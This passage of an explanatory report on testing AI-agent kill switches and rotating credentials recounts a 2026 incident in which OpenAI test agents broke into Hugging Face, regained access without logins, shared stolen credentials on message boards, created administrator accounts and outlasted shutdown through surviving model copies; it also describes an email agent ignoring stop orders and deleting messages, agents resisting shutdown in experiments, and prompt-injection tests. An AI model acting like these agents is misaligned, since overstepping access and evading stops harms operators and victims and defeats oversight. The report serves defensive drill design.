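The agents kept this access for almost nine days. A halt on 27 June would have ended it about eight days sooner, although it might not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which relied on different flaws.

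OpenAI responded quickly once it recognised the break-in, opening a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July and getting a rebuilt server running by 01:16 the next morning. It also blocked the flaw and stopped giving the shared credential to new jobs. Rotating the credential alone would have achieved little, because each new job would have received the replacement.

But the agents' next route did not depend on the credentials OpenAI had revoked. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, an agent reached a public website through the rebuilt server. Later that day, agents set up a new message board using requests that needed no login. By 9 July they had also obtained one-year anonymous access tokens from the server.

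Revoking a credential can't stop a caller that doesn't need one or can get a replacement without logging in. When the shop checks that a revoked database password no longer works, it should therefore also try a query with no password.

OpenAI also restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders handling the July outage did not know how significant the agents' messages to each other were, although another team had seen such messages in May. The research model behind most of the attack had been trained while agents could use the earlier message board. Replacing credentials and rebuilding the server did not change what the model had learned.

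### Credentials that were already public

Before they got into Hugging Face's production systems, the agents relied on credentials that other people had leaked. In May they used one exposed Hugging Face user token, and later found six more. On 9 July they found a login in a public archive of posts from the text-sharing site Pastebin. It was for an account at a company OpenAI calls Organization 1. The next day they found 14 Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face. All 14 allowed the holder to publish files.

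OpenAI does not say how old any of these credentials were or how long they had been public, so nobody can tell from its report whether a 90-day rotation schedule would have disabled them in time.

The users could have replaced their tokens, and Hugging Face, as the issuer, could have revoked them. Hugging Face could also have searched for working tokens in the public datasets it hosts, which were the largest source of the leaked AWS keys Truffle Security found. But revoking all 14 tokens might only have delayed the agents, since anyone can open a free Hugging Face account.

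The agents stole other credentials directly from Hugging Face and OpenAI. The table shows how soon they used four of the credentials they found or stole.

| Credential | Who could replace it | When agents obtained it (UTC) | Next recorded use in the attacks | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login for Organization 1 | The account holder or Organization 1 | 9 July, 18:14 | Uploading files | 45 minutes |
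| 14 Hugging Face user tokens | The users or Hugging Face | 10 July, 09:41 | Publishing a malicious dataset | 19 hours |
| Key to Hugging Face's private network | Hugging Face | 11 July, 20:18 | Joining the private network | 27 hours |
| Artifactory signing key | OpenAI | 13 July, 08:46 | Listing the server's users and permissions | 30 minutes |

If the owners had revoked each credential within an hour of the agents obtaining it, they would have blocked the uses of the user tokens and the network key. If they had taken a full day, they would have blocked only the use of the network key. But when the agents obtained a credential, the owners did not yet know the agents had it.

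SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends short-lived credentials because the agents relied heavily on exposed service credentials once they could run code at Hugging Face. A network key that expired after 24 hours would have stopped working before its first recorded use. But the agents also collected temporary cloud credentials from Hugging Face's machines, and while they could still run code there, they could probably have collected the replacements for expired credentials too.

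### What an hour's delay can mean

Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, an average of about 163 an hour over 108 hours.

Hugging Face also says that the attackers spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure, in a passage reproduced in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Dividing the 17,600 actions by that time gives about 290 an hour, which overstates the average because, according to the security vendor Anzenna, 4,914 of the actions came in the first two days, before the agents had touched Hugging Face.

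The agents' pace varied a lot from day to day. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 1,135 actions for 10 July and 7,677 for 11 July, or about 47 and 320 an hour. On 11 July, the busiest day, revoking a useful credential an hour late could have allowed about 320 more actions. Thousands of the recorded actions failed, so the count is a poor measure of damage. It also includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover, mostly from logs on one outside machine that the agents used as a base.

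Many agents contributed to the total. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

The message board made stolen credentials harder to contain. On 11 July, agents obtained credentials from a Hugging Face production machine at 04:38 UTC and posted them on the board 26 minutes later. After that, Hugging Face had to revoke the credentials, because hundreds of other agents could read the post and stopping the agents that had stolen them would not have been enough.

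### Late detection

OpenAI did not detect the Hugging Face attack while it was happening. Its next major alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended, and concerned unusual activity on its own network. In the five and a half hours after the alert, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's credential store, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, and created another administrator account. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, three minutes after one agent had completed its assigned task.

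OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind a severe alert if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, a pause at 12:33 would have come more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. False alarms will sometimes interrupt useful work, but restarting a test is usually much easier than replacing 956 secrets.

OpenAI also missed the theft of its Artifactory signing key. Like Microsoft's 2016 key, it let a thief make new tokens. Agents stole the key on 13 July and left a copy in the server's stored files. On 19 July, agents running a different model found the copy and used it to make a working administrator token. Revoking individual tokens would not have helped while the signing key remained valid.

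Weekly rotation would have had about a six in seven chance of replacing the key during those six days. But OpenAI did not fix the flaw that had exposed the key until 20 July, so the agents might have stolen the replacement too. OpenAI needed to know about the theft both to replace the key and to fix the flaw.

OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident. It had such monitors in July but was not running them on these tests.

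### The credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with Organization 1. The responders asked Hugging Face to replace them, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two during its own response. Hugging Face's investigation had also found OpenAI's Artifactory address and the same Organization 1 account. The two companies then realised that they were probably investigating the same attack.

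Hugging Face had acted before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published four days earlier, said the company had replaced the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and begun replacing other secrets as a precaution. It also advised users to replace their access tokens.

If Hugging Face had waited for OpenAI's request, the stolen credentials could have stayed valid for another week. Hugging Face's record of which credentials it had replaced, and why, also helped the companies connect their investigations. The shop could keep a similar record for its refund key, without storing the key itself.

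Hugging Face's response may have started late. Much of the attack took place over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day. Hugging Face does not say how long an alert went unanswered.

### How OpenAI stopped the agents

The attack on Hugging Face slowed before OpenAI knew about it. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, but Wijk and colleagues could not establish why, so the slowdown is not evidence that a kill switch worked.

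On 19 July, responders began ending the active ExploitGym runs. By the next day they had also blocked new runs so that the test could not start again. They also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages, and initially cut off all outbound network access for the research jobs. OpenAI then removed Artifactory from that environment.

Stopping the research model took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all jobs using its family of models were shut down, and OpenAI had locked away the files containing the models. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of others derived from it. On 29 July, it found and shut down another saved version from the same family that was still receiving a little traffic. This last known shutdown came ten days after responders began stopping the test, partly because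 OpenAI had not found every copy earlier.

Neither OpenAI's report nor Hugging Face's disclosure mentions rehearsing any stop mechanism before the incident, though OpenAI may have held drills without reporting them. Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's response. In late August, OpenAI was still developing a tool to halt every test of a chosen type across the company, so the responders on 19 July did not have one. It was also still clarifying who could order a stop.

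## How should a kill switch be tested, and how often?

A kill switch is rarely used, so it can break without anyone noticing. For example, an engineer might set the harness to restart after a crash, which could also restart it after the switch shuts it down, or someone might rotate the administrator password that the switch needs to revoke keys. Safety engineers call this a latent fault, one that stays hidden until someone uses or tests the mechanism. Frequent planned drills shorten the time a fault can go undetected, so the switch is less likely to be broken when an emergency occurs.

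### The chance that the switch is broken

Engineers face the same problem with emergency shut-offs in chemical plants. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, calls a periodic test for hidden faults a "proof test". The arithmetic used for proof tests also works for a kill switch.

Suppose faults arise at random at a rate of λ a year, and the shop tests its switch every T years. The switch works just after a test, and the chance that it has broken t years later is 1 − e^(−λt). An emergency could come at any moment between two tests, so the shop needs the average of this chance over the whole interval:

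mean chance of failure = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT)

When λT is small, this is about λT/2. The chance of a fault during the interval is then about λT, and a fault occurs halfway through on average, so the switch stays broken for the remaining half.

| Test interval | One fault every two years | One fault a year | Four faults a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 21% | 37% | 75% |
| Quarterly | 6% | 12% | 37% |
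| Monthly | 2% | 4% | 15% |
| Weekly | 0.5% | 1% | 4% |

If a kill switch develops one fault a year, testing it monthly instead of yearly cuts the chance of failure by 33 percentage points. Testing it weekly instead of monthly cuts that chance by only three more points.

The shop has to guess its fault rate until it has run some drills. If 12 monthly drills find three faults, the rate is about three a year, and the mean chance that the switch would fail when needed is about 12%. Finding no faults is weaker evidence of reliability than it may seem, because a shop with a true rate of 1.5 faults a year would still have a 5% chance of finding none in two years.

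### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that each test finds every fault. Suppose the monthly tests miss one fault in five, and only a thorough yearly test finds the rest. With one fault a year, the mean chance of failure is about 12% instead of 4%. Running the same monthly test weekly would lower it only to 10%, so the shop would gain more from a better test than from more frequent testing.

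The estimate also assumes that the shop repairs faults immediately. If each repair takes two weeks and the agent keeps running meanwhile, one fault a year adds almost four percentage points to the share of time the agent runs without a working kill switch. That is about as much as undetected faults contribute under monthly testing. The shop can avoid this by keeping the agent off until the switch works again, or by taking away the agent's refund key.

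The steady fault rate is the least realistic assumption. Software usually breaks because somebody changed something, not because it wears out like a valve. If the shop releases a new harness every two weeks and one release in 26 breaks the switch, it has one fault a year on average. Testing the switch before each release would catch that fault. The same applies to a new model, a new tool or a rotated credential. Scheduled tests are still necessary because some changes happen without the shop's knowledge, such as when the payment company changes how it handles deleted keys.

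A second way to stop the agent helps, provided the shop tests it separately. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies are experimenting with layers of defences because powerful AI systems run across many computers and no single switch shuts them off. Suppose ending the harness and revoking the refund key would each stop new refunds, and each breaks once a year, independently. If the shop tests each one monthly, the average chance that both are broken at the same time is about 0.2%. But a drill that uses both together passes as long as either works, so one of them could stay broken for years.

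The 0.2% figure also holds only if the two stops fail independently. If both need the same administrator login, and that login fails once in ten years, monthly tests leave a 0.4% chance that a login failure has disabled both stops, which is a bigger risk than the separate faults.

### Knight Capital's untested stop

In 2012 the US broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because a trading program did not stop. The program did not use an AI model. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives the details in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

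Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. An old feature called Power Peg had a counter that stopped it once it had bought or sold enough shares. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg would still stop, and nobody found out for seven years that it would not.

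In July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of its eight SMARS servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old feature called Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which kept trading without counting the shares it had already traded.

In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and short positions of about $3.15 billion. If the loss had built up evenly, a halt after five minutes would have saved roughly $400 million.

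Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS, its order router, when it malfunctioned, and no clear guidance on when to disconnect it from the market. Its technology staff looked for the cause while the router kept sending orders. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Staff who had rehearsed disconnecting the router would have had a safer option than changing its code under pressure.

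Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Knight's position-monitoring tool also fell behind during heavy trading and gave inaccurate reports. Drills held only at quiet times would not reveal a fault like that.

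Knight had reviewed its controls the year before, listing them and confirming that they worked as intended, but it did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Staff later disagreed about whether they had to evaluate the controls or just confirm that the controls existed. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle charges that it had broken the rule on controlling such risks.

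The SEC's order says that a simple second check of the July installation could have prevented the disaster, and that a written rule requiring a retest of Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the broken counter. Deleting the unused code in 2003 would have been even better.

### A drill for the support agent

*Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, an opinion piece by the behavioural scientist Gleb Tsipursky, suggests a drill for a broadband provider. An authorised employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes to make, including a pending message to a supplier and a queued account update, then withdraws its permission halfway through. Somebody then checks independently whether the queued actions stopped, whether the credentials still work, whether delegated tasks ended and whether the logs recorded it all. Tsipursky reports no trials of the drill,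 but it covers most of the ways an agent's work can continue after a stop order.

The online shop could run a fuller version:

1. The shop writes down what "stopped" means, with a time limit for each outside system.
2. It gives the agent realistic work, some of it queued or passed to the fraud checker.
3. It sends an alert to the on-call person, who decides what to stop and gives the order.
4. Another employee records every later effect in the outside systems.
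5. That employee tries all the old credentials.
6. The shop checks that nothing restarts.
7. It restores the service and times how long that takes.
8. It repairs whatever failed and repeats the drill.

The time limits in step 1 should depend on how much harm the agent could do through each system. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about military systems, proposes that people must be able to stop or contain an AI system's unauthorised actions "within the time the mission requires". The shop might allow five minutes for refunds and an hour for reading email. It might also decide that no queued or scheduled action may take effect after the order to stop.

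For comparison, the same article describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, stopped its own agents. During a cybersecurity test, agents took unapproved actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. After the institute detected unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026, it ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, which would be slow for an agent that pays out refunds.

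For step 2, the shop can create test customers whose refunds go to its own cards. When the order to stop comes, the agent should have one refund in progress, five in the nightly queue, a voucher scheduled for the next morning and a batch of claims with the fraud checker. The work should use every kind of tool, because Khan tested agent frameworks and found that one cancel button could stop some tools but not others. A colleague could also start a second copy of the harness without telling the on-call person.

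The alert in step 3 should describe a symptom, such as unusual refunds, without naming the agent. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga argues in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that stopping an agent is easy compared with knowing which one to stop, acting in time and proving afterwards what it did. A drill that names the agent in advance would not test any of these harder tasks.

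In experiments, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so the drill must measure effects in outside systems rather than rely on the agent's own report. The shop should take its figures from the payment company's records and the mail service's logs. The harness's own log is a poor substitute because a second copy of the harness may not write to it.

### Reading the results

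Suppose the alert arrives at 10:00 on a Tuesday. The on-call person decides to stop the support agent at 10:09, and the screen shows "stopped" at 10:11. The employee in step 4 then records these results:

| Outside system | Last effect | Effects after the screen showed "stopped" |
|---|---|---|
| Payment company, direct refunds | 10:12 | 1 refund |
| Mail service | 10:49 | 14 emails read by the second copy |
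| Order history | 13:30 | 9 lookups by the fraud checker |
| Payment company, nightly queue | 02:00 the next day | 5 refunds |
| Mailing service | 09:00 the next day | 1 voucher |

The time to stop is 22 hours 51 minutes, from the decision at 10:09 to the voucher at 09:00 the next day. The drill also found 30 residual actions, which the shop should list by type as well as count, because six unwanted refunds cost it more than 14 emails being read. It should also record the nine minutes between the alert and the decision, because the agent was still working during that time.

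If the shop had watched for only an hour, it would have missed the voucher and all the queued refunds. Monitoring has to continue until every queue and schedule the agent could use has run at least once.

The shop can now change the nightly program and the mailing service so that both check the agent's permission before acting, and add the fraud checker's token to the stop order. When it repeats the drill, the mailbox will probably be the slowest route, and the last email might be read after 31 minutes. The limit for that route should stay at the 62 minutes worked out earlier, even if the drill is faster, because the token may be newer next time. If a drill takes longer than the calculated limit, there is a route or a delay that the shop did not know about.

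The employee should try the old credentials from a machine other than the agent's, and should also try each service with no credential, since OpenAI's agents needed none to get back online. To check for restarts, the shop can reboot the agent's machine and leave the agent off overnight, so that any program set to restart it automatically has time to do so.

The test includes restoring the service, because staff will hesitate to use a kill switch if they don't know how to undo it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the US agencies' voluntary guidance includes confirming containment before agents resume work. The agencies wrote it for companies that train and test advanced models, but the same order makes sense for the shop. If the second copy is still running when the shop issues a new refund key, it may fetch the key too.

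Customers keep writing while the agent is off, so the drill also shows whether staff can answer the email by hand. According to the article in Eurasia Review, military operators should likewise be able to continue essential work without the AI. If two employees can clear only a third of the morning's messages, the manager should know that before deciding how long the agent can stay off.

The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, asks organisations how long it would take to rotate every credential and when they last did it "for real rather than on paper". To answer, the shop could occasionally replace all the agent's credentials at the end of a drill. SANS also asks whether an alert on a Saturday would reach anyone within the hour, and the only convincing way to find out is to send one on a Saturday.

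### Testing agents as a team

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells an agent to stand down, then checks that the agent can no longer access systems and is no longer doing anything. Under the proposal, the organisation must run the drill while agents are working together, and should give agents no access to its systems until it is sure that they will stop when told to.

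The argument for testing agents together is based on the Hugging Face attack, since tests of single agents can miss what hundreds do as a group. Ordinary agents can also restart each other. Suppose the fraud checker sends an unanswered claim back to the support agent every ten minutes, and each claim automatically starts the harness. A drill on the support agent alone would pass, but with both agents running, the support agent would restart ten minutes after the stop.

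The condition about access is harder to apply literally. An agent without credentials cannot take part in a realistic drill, because there is nothing to revoke. The shop could instead give it access in stages, testing it first on a copy of the customer database, then with a refund key limited to £50 a day, and raising the limit only after a successful drill. Tsipursky similarly recommends using successful tests to justify wider permissions and fixing whatever failed before permissions expand.

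Drills cannot make an organisation completely sure that its kill switch will work. Axios reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. A drill with a cooperative agent tests the switch, the staff and the outside systems, but it gives much less information about an agent that hides copies of itself. This is one reason to put the strongest stops in systems that the agent cannot change.

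Tsipursky also suggests hiding a malicious instruction in a document the agent will summarise, to see whether the agent obeys it. That test is worth running, but it measures how easily somebody can mislead the agent rather than whether the kill switch works. In IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, the AI company Scale AI says its testers got a professional services firm's agents to break their rules 68% of the time in one recent project. The shop should assume somebody will eventually mislead its agent too, and it could use a hidden instruction to start a drill.

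### Test copies and the live system

The safest place for a drill is a copy of the system with invented customers and no real money, but an agent can behave differently on a copy. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes the case of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, who had used an open-source agent called OpenClaw on a test inbox for weeks. It had behaved well there. On 23 February 2026, she connected it to her real email and told it to suggest deletions but wait for her approval.

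Yue's real inbox was much bigger. While condensing the mail to fit the model's working memory, the agent appears to have lost the instruction to wait, and it began deleting messages. Yue used her phone to tell it to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer hosting it. The America First Policy Institute, a US think tank, says she tried many times to stop it.

Her tests had not covered the amount of mail in the real inbox or the need to stop the agent from a distance. A test inbox with as many messages as the real one might have revealed that the agent could lose the instruction. Trying to stop the agent from her phone while it was busy might have shown that a chat message was an unreliable kill switch, because it worked only if the model read and obeyed it.

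The shop's test copy will have similar gaps. It probably has one worker instead of ten and its own set of credentials. It also won't include a forgotten second harness on somebody's laptop, which only a drill on the live system can find.

Drills on live systems can do damage, though. In October 2011, the year before its great loss, Knight Capital used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery exercise. Nobody made sure the data was gone afterwards, and one trading desk's system was still using it when the market opened on Monday. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million as a result. The shop should therefore mark every test refund, voucher and customer, and search for them before reopening.

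Stopping the agent can also break other systems. If the returns page still shares the agent's refund key, a live drill will also take the page down for customers. An organisation whose first drill goes badly may give up on drills, just as Microsoft stopped rotating its consumer keys after an outage. The shop can reduce the risk by running the full drill on the test copy first, then stopping one of the ten live workers, and stopping all ten only if both steps go well.

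No single kind of test covers everything at a reasonable price, so the shop might combine several:

| Test | When | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic test that stops a test agent and tries its credentials | Before every change, and weekly | Staff, alerts and anything only the live system has |
| Full drill on the test copy | Monthly | Forgotten copies, real workloads and real suppliers |
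| Live drill at a quiet time | Quarterly, and after a major change | Faults that appear only under heavy load, and slow responses at night |
| Unannounced live drill at a busy time or on a weekend | Yearly | Agents that actively evade the stop |

These intervals are a judgement and do not come from any standard. An agent that only drafts replies for staff to send may need fewer drills. One that can move large sums within minutes needs more, and its operator should also set automatic limits, because the on-call person may take nine minutes just to decide whether to stop it.

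By the formula, the schedule is weakest against faults that only the yearly unannounced drill can reveal. If one such fault, weekend alerts reaching nobody, arises once every two years, there is a 21% chance that the alerts are broken when a real weekend emergency comes. Sending a test message one Saturday a month would reduce that chance to 2% without stopping the agent.

### The cost of stopping useful work

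Stopping an agent can leave a software migration, a customer's request or a report half-finished. According to the Finnish electronics magazine ETN, the security company Check Point believes that every agent needs a kill switch but that operators should use it as a last resort. Users may look for ways around a security mechanism that interrupts work too readily.

Check Point distinguishes between hijacked agents and overeager ones. When an outsider has taken control of an agent, the company wants an immediate automatic stop, since a person would react too slowly. It considers overeager agents much more common. These agents meet an obstacle and use a forbidden tool or delete files to finish their task. Check Point would steer them with software that compares each planned action with the original task, blocks the dangerous ones and offers the agent a safe alternative.

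In Check Point's own experiments, offering agents an alternative to a dangerous action prevented attacks about as well as blocking the action. The agents also finished their tasks almost as often as with no security mechanism. These were research experiments, not product tests, and they compared steering with blocking single actions, so they don't show when an operator can safely leave an agent running.

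For the shop, steering seems right when the support agent tries to refund the wrong order and the check catches it. Steering is riskier once unexplained refunds have gone out, because the check has missed something and may miss it again. The manager often won't be able to tell in the first few minutes whether somebody has hijacked the agent. Stopping the agent for an hour delays some replies, but that usually does less harm than guessing wrongly.

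A narrower stop also preserves useful work. In IT Brew, Jared Phipps of JetStream Security compares a broad shutdown to closing an assembly plant because one machine has a problem. He would isolate the faulty agent and restart it. He says most misbehaving agents are only stuck in a loop that runs up the bill. A restart may be enough for those, but it won't help if the agent goes back to the same fraudulent email. The shop should practise stopping one agent and stopping all of them, because it can't use the narrow stop when nobody knows which agent is at fault.

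Every real use of the kill switch also tests it, so drills matter more when steering and narrow stops reduce how often the switch is used. If the shop stops its agent about once a month for real reasons, it will soon discover a broken switch, although this may happen at a bad moment. If steering works so well that the shop needs the switch only once in three years, and it holds no drills, then with an average of one fault a year there is a 95% chance that the switch has broken by the time it is needed.

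## How common is neglect, and what does it cost compared with upkeep?

Surveys from 2026 suggest that many organisations rotate only a minority of their machine credentials on schedule, and that few regularly test a way to shut down their AI systems. The exact percentages are unreliable, partly because companies that sell a remedy published many of them. None of the surveys compares the cost of neglect with that of upkeep, so the comparison below uses invented figures. With these figures, automated rotation saves labour if the yearly chance of an emergency is above about 14%, and manual rotation only above about 68%.

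### The five surveys

Baron (2026) reports on a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body. The other sources are SANS Institute's *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026), Akeyless' *State of AI Agent Identity Security Report* (2026), Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026) and a poll by ISACA (2026), an association for IT audit, security and privacy professionals.

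| Survey | Who answered | Date | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron | 228 IT and security professionals | January 2026 | Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and co-wrote the questions |
| SANS Institute | Over 500 security professionals, mostly in the US | Published March 2026 | SANS sells security training, and sponsors supported the research |
| Akeyless | 400 IT and security staff at organisations with over 500 employees | January and February 2026 | Akeyless sells credential management and commissioned the survey |
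| ISACA | Over 3,400 audit, security and privacy professionals | Published March and May 2026 | ISACA sells AI courses and qualifications |
| Kiteworks | 459 security, compliance and technology staff, mostly at organisations with at least 1,000 employees | April to June 2026 | Kiteworks sells data-security software |

### How often organisations rotate credentials

The Cloud Security Alliance asked organisations how often they rotate or refresh the credentials their AI agents use. A third of respondents were unsure, and 9% said rarely or never. Another 21% said monthly or less often, 17% said daily or weekly, and 20% said continuously or at each use. "Monthly or less often" could mean anything from every 30 days to once a year, so the answers don't show how many organisations would meet a 90-day schedule.

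The survey counted people, though Baron writes that a third of organisations are unsure. Someone in IT may not know what a colleague in engineering does. 18% of respondents said their organisations used no AI agents, and if they answered the rotation question too, many of them were probably among the unsure. With 228 answers, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way on the 33%.

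In a SANS survey about all machine credentials, including those that no agent uses, only 8% of respondents said they rotate more than three-quarters of these credentials every 90 days. Greene (2026) reports in *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* that 59% rotate fewer than half of them quarterly, and that sponsors had no role in designing or analysing the survey. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* (2026), 15% do not know their rotation rate. If these answers don't overlap, the remaining 18% rotate between half and three-quarters.

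The 59% is safer to quote than SANS's headline figure, which is that 92% "fail to rotate the majority" of these credentials on a 90-day cycle. SANS's own numbers don't support the 92%, because it counts everyone outside the top 8%, including the 18% who apparently do rotate a majority and the 15% who don't know. ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* (2026) also drops the word "majority" and reports that 92% of organisations fail to rotate on a 90-day cycle.

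### Whether anyone tests the kill switch

ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* (2026) reports that 12% of respondents to ISACA's poll said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) says that another 39% did not know whether they had a documented process. The remaining 49% either had no such process or did not test it regularly. Excluding those who did not know, about one in five respondents reported regular tests. The question covered all kinds of AI systems, including chatbots that take no actions.

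ISACA also asked how quickly respondents could halt an AI system after a security incident. More than half (56%) did not know, 32% believed they could do it within an hour, and 7% said it would take longer. Only 12% have a process that they test regularly, so at least 20% of respondents believe they could halt a system within an hour even though their organisation does not regularly test its process for doing so.

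Kiteworks reports that 23% of organisations with AI in production have never tested their ability to terminate an agent. Its other figures make it very unlikely that the remaining 77% have all done so. Only 30% of all respondents had a kill switch, while 64% had AI in production. Even if every kill switch belonged to an organisation with AI in production, 53% of those organisations would have none. At least 30% of them therefore have no kill switch but aren't counted among those that never tested. They may have chosen another answer, or tested something they did not call a kill switch.

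The company is also inconsistent about how many organisations have a kill switch. The same report gives both 30% and 21%. A note explains that the 30% refers to a documented ability to terminate agents, and that the survey measured automated session termination separately, but the report calls both figures kill-switch deployment. *AI Governance Gap Continues Growing* (2026), a Kiteworks marketing post, changes the 79% without a switch to 79% without a "tested" one.

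The post also wrongly says that Kiteworks had forecast 60% for that figure, and uses this to claim that the gap had grown. Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk* (2025) reports that 60% of an earlier sample had no kill switch at the time, and forecasts that 24% to 36% would still lack basic containment controls by the end of the year. The samples differ and the definition changed, so the figures can't show whether organisations got better or worse.

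None of these answers shows whether a test was a discussion around a table or a drill that followed every queued refund. The same is true of a survey of more than 300 IT decision-makers by the backup company Keepit, although that survey covered recovery plans rather than kill switches. Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026) reports that 94% were confident that their disaster recovery plans covered agentic AI, but only 32% tested those plans monthly. Monthly testing is a demanding standard, and an organisation that tests quarterly might have good reason to be confident.

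### Why the figures are weak evidence

Survey respondents often don't know what their organisation does. In the Kiteworks survey, 49% could not name the system that collects their security logs without asking a colleague. In the same survey, 33% said they send logs of AI access to a central system but only 29% said they produce any such logs, so some of these answers must be wrong. Kiteworks discloses this and suggests that some people described their policy or intentions instead of what their systems do. Answers about rotation and kill switches could easily have the same problem.

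The seller also chooses the survey's definitions. Akeyless' *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Outpacing Identity Security* (2026) reports that every organisation surveyed uses some form of persistent credential for its agents. But its list of persistent credentials includes OAuth tokens, many of which expire within hours, so almost any organisation with a working agent would count. The finding that only 44% know where all their agents' credentials are stored is more informative, because an organisation can't rotate a credential it can't find.

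Surveys of identity-related breaches in the previous 12 months give widely different results. SANS found that 55% of organisations had suffered at least one attack that led to unauthorised access. Sophos' *The State of Identity Security 2026* (2026) asked 5,000 people, "Has your organization experienced any identity-related security breaches in the past 12 months?", and Security Management (2026) reports the result as 71%. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026) puts the figure at nine in ten. The samples and wording differ, but a spread of 35 points is a reason not to rely on any one survey.

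The errors go in both directions. A security manager may overstate their own controls, which hides neglect, while a seller benefits from publishing the most alarming numbers. Readers therefore can't correct the figures just by lowering them. Neglect still seems common, because Truffle Security's tests of leaked AWS keys, which didn't rely on anybody's answers, also suggest that it is.

### What each side costs

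Neglect costs nothing in most years. When something does go wrong, the organisation may have to pay for:

- emergency replacement, as when Cloudflare replaced more than 5,000 credentials after its 2023 break-in
- outages, when a hurried replacement breaks a program that nobody knew was using the key
- investigation of what the thief or the agent did
- misuse of money or data, which can happen quickly: Knight Capital lost over $460 million through a trading program it could not stop in time
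- lost work, if it has to stop every agent because it can't isolate one

Upkeep requires people to build and maintain automation and spend time on drills every year. Failed rotations can cause outages, as they did at Microsoft and Cloudflare, and a live drill interrupts useful work.

Akeyless has the most direct figures on the consequences of neglect. Its respondents estimated that detecting a compromised agent takes 14 hours on average, and that containing and repairing the damage takes nearly a week. They also reported spending an average of more than $1 million over the past year on problems with agents' identities and credentials.

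The 14-hour estimate is probably too optimistic, because it can only draw on compromises that somebody detected. The leaked keys that Demir and colleagues found had been public for a year on average. The $1 million average is also hard to interpret. At $100 an hour, it would pay for 10,000 hours of work, or about five people for a year, so a few very large losses may account for much of it. Not all of it is a cost of neglect, since a well-prepared organisation would still have incidents.

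On upkeep, the Cloud Security Alliance asked how much engineering time it takes to implement and maintain authentication for a typical agent. About a third of respondents were unsure. The median estimate among the rest was one to three days, though 7% of all respondents said more than ten. This work includes much more than rotation, but the figure helps estimate one item on the list, the cost of not being able to isolate an agent.

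According to Baron, 43% of respondents said that agents use shared service accounts. In an invented example, a company runs 20 agents on one account, and each saves £40 of staff time an hour. If one agent misbehaves and the company has to disable the account for six hours, it loses £4,800 of work, compared with £240 if it could stop that agent alone. If giving each agent its own credential takes two eight-hour days at £50 an hour, the change would cost £16,000 for all 20. Counting only lost work, the company would recover that at the fourth such stop. If stops are rare, the better argument for separate credentials is that staff will hesitate to disable an account that 20 agents need.

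### A worked example of rotation

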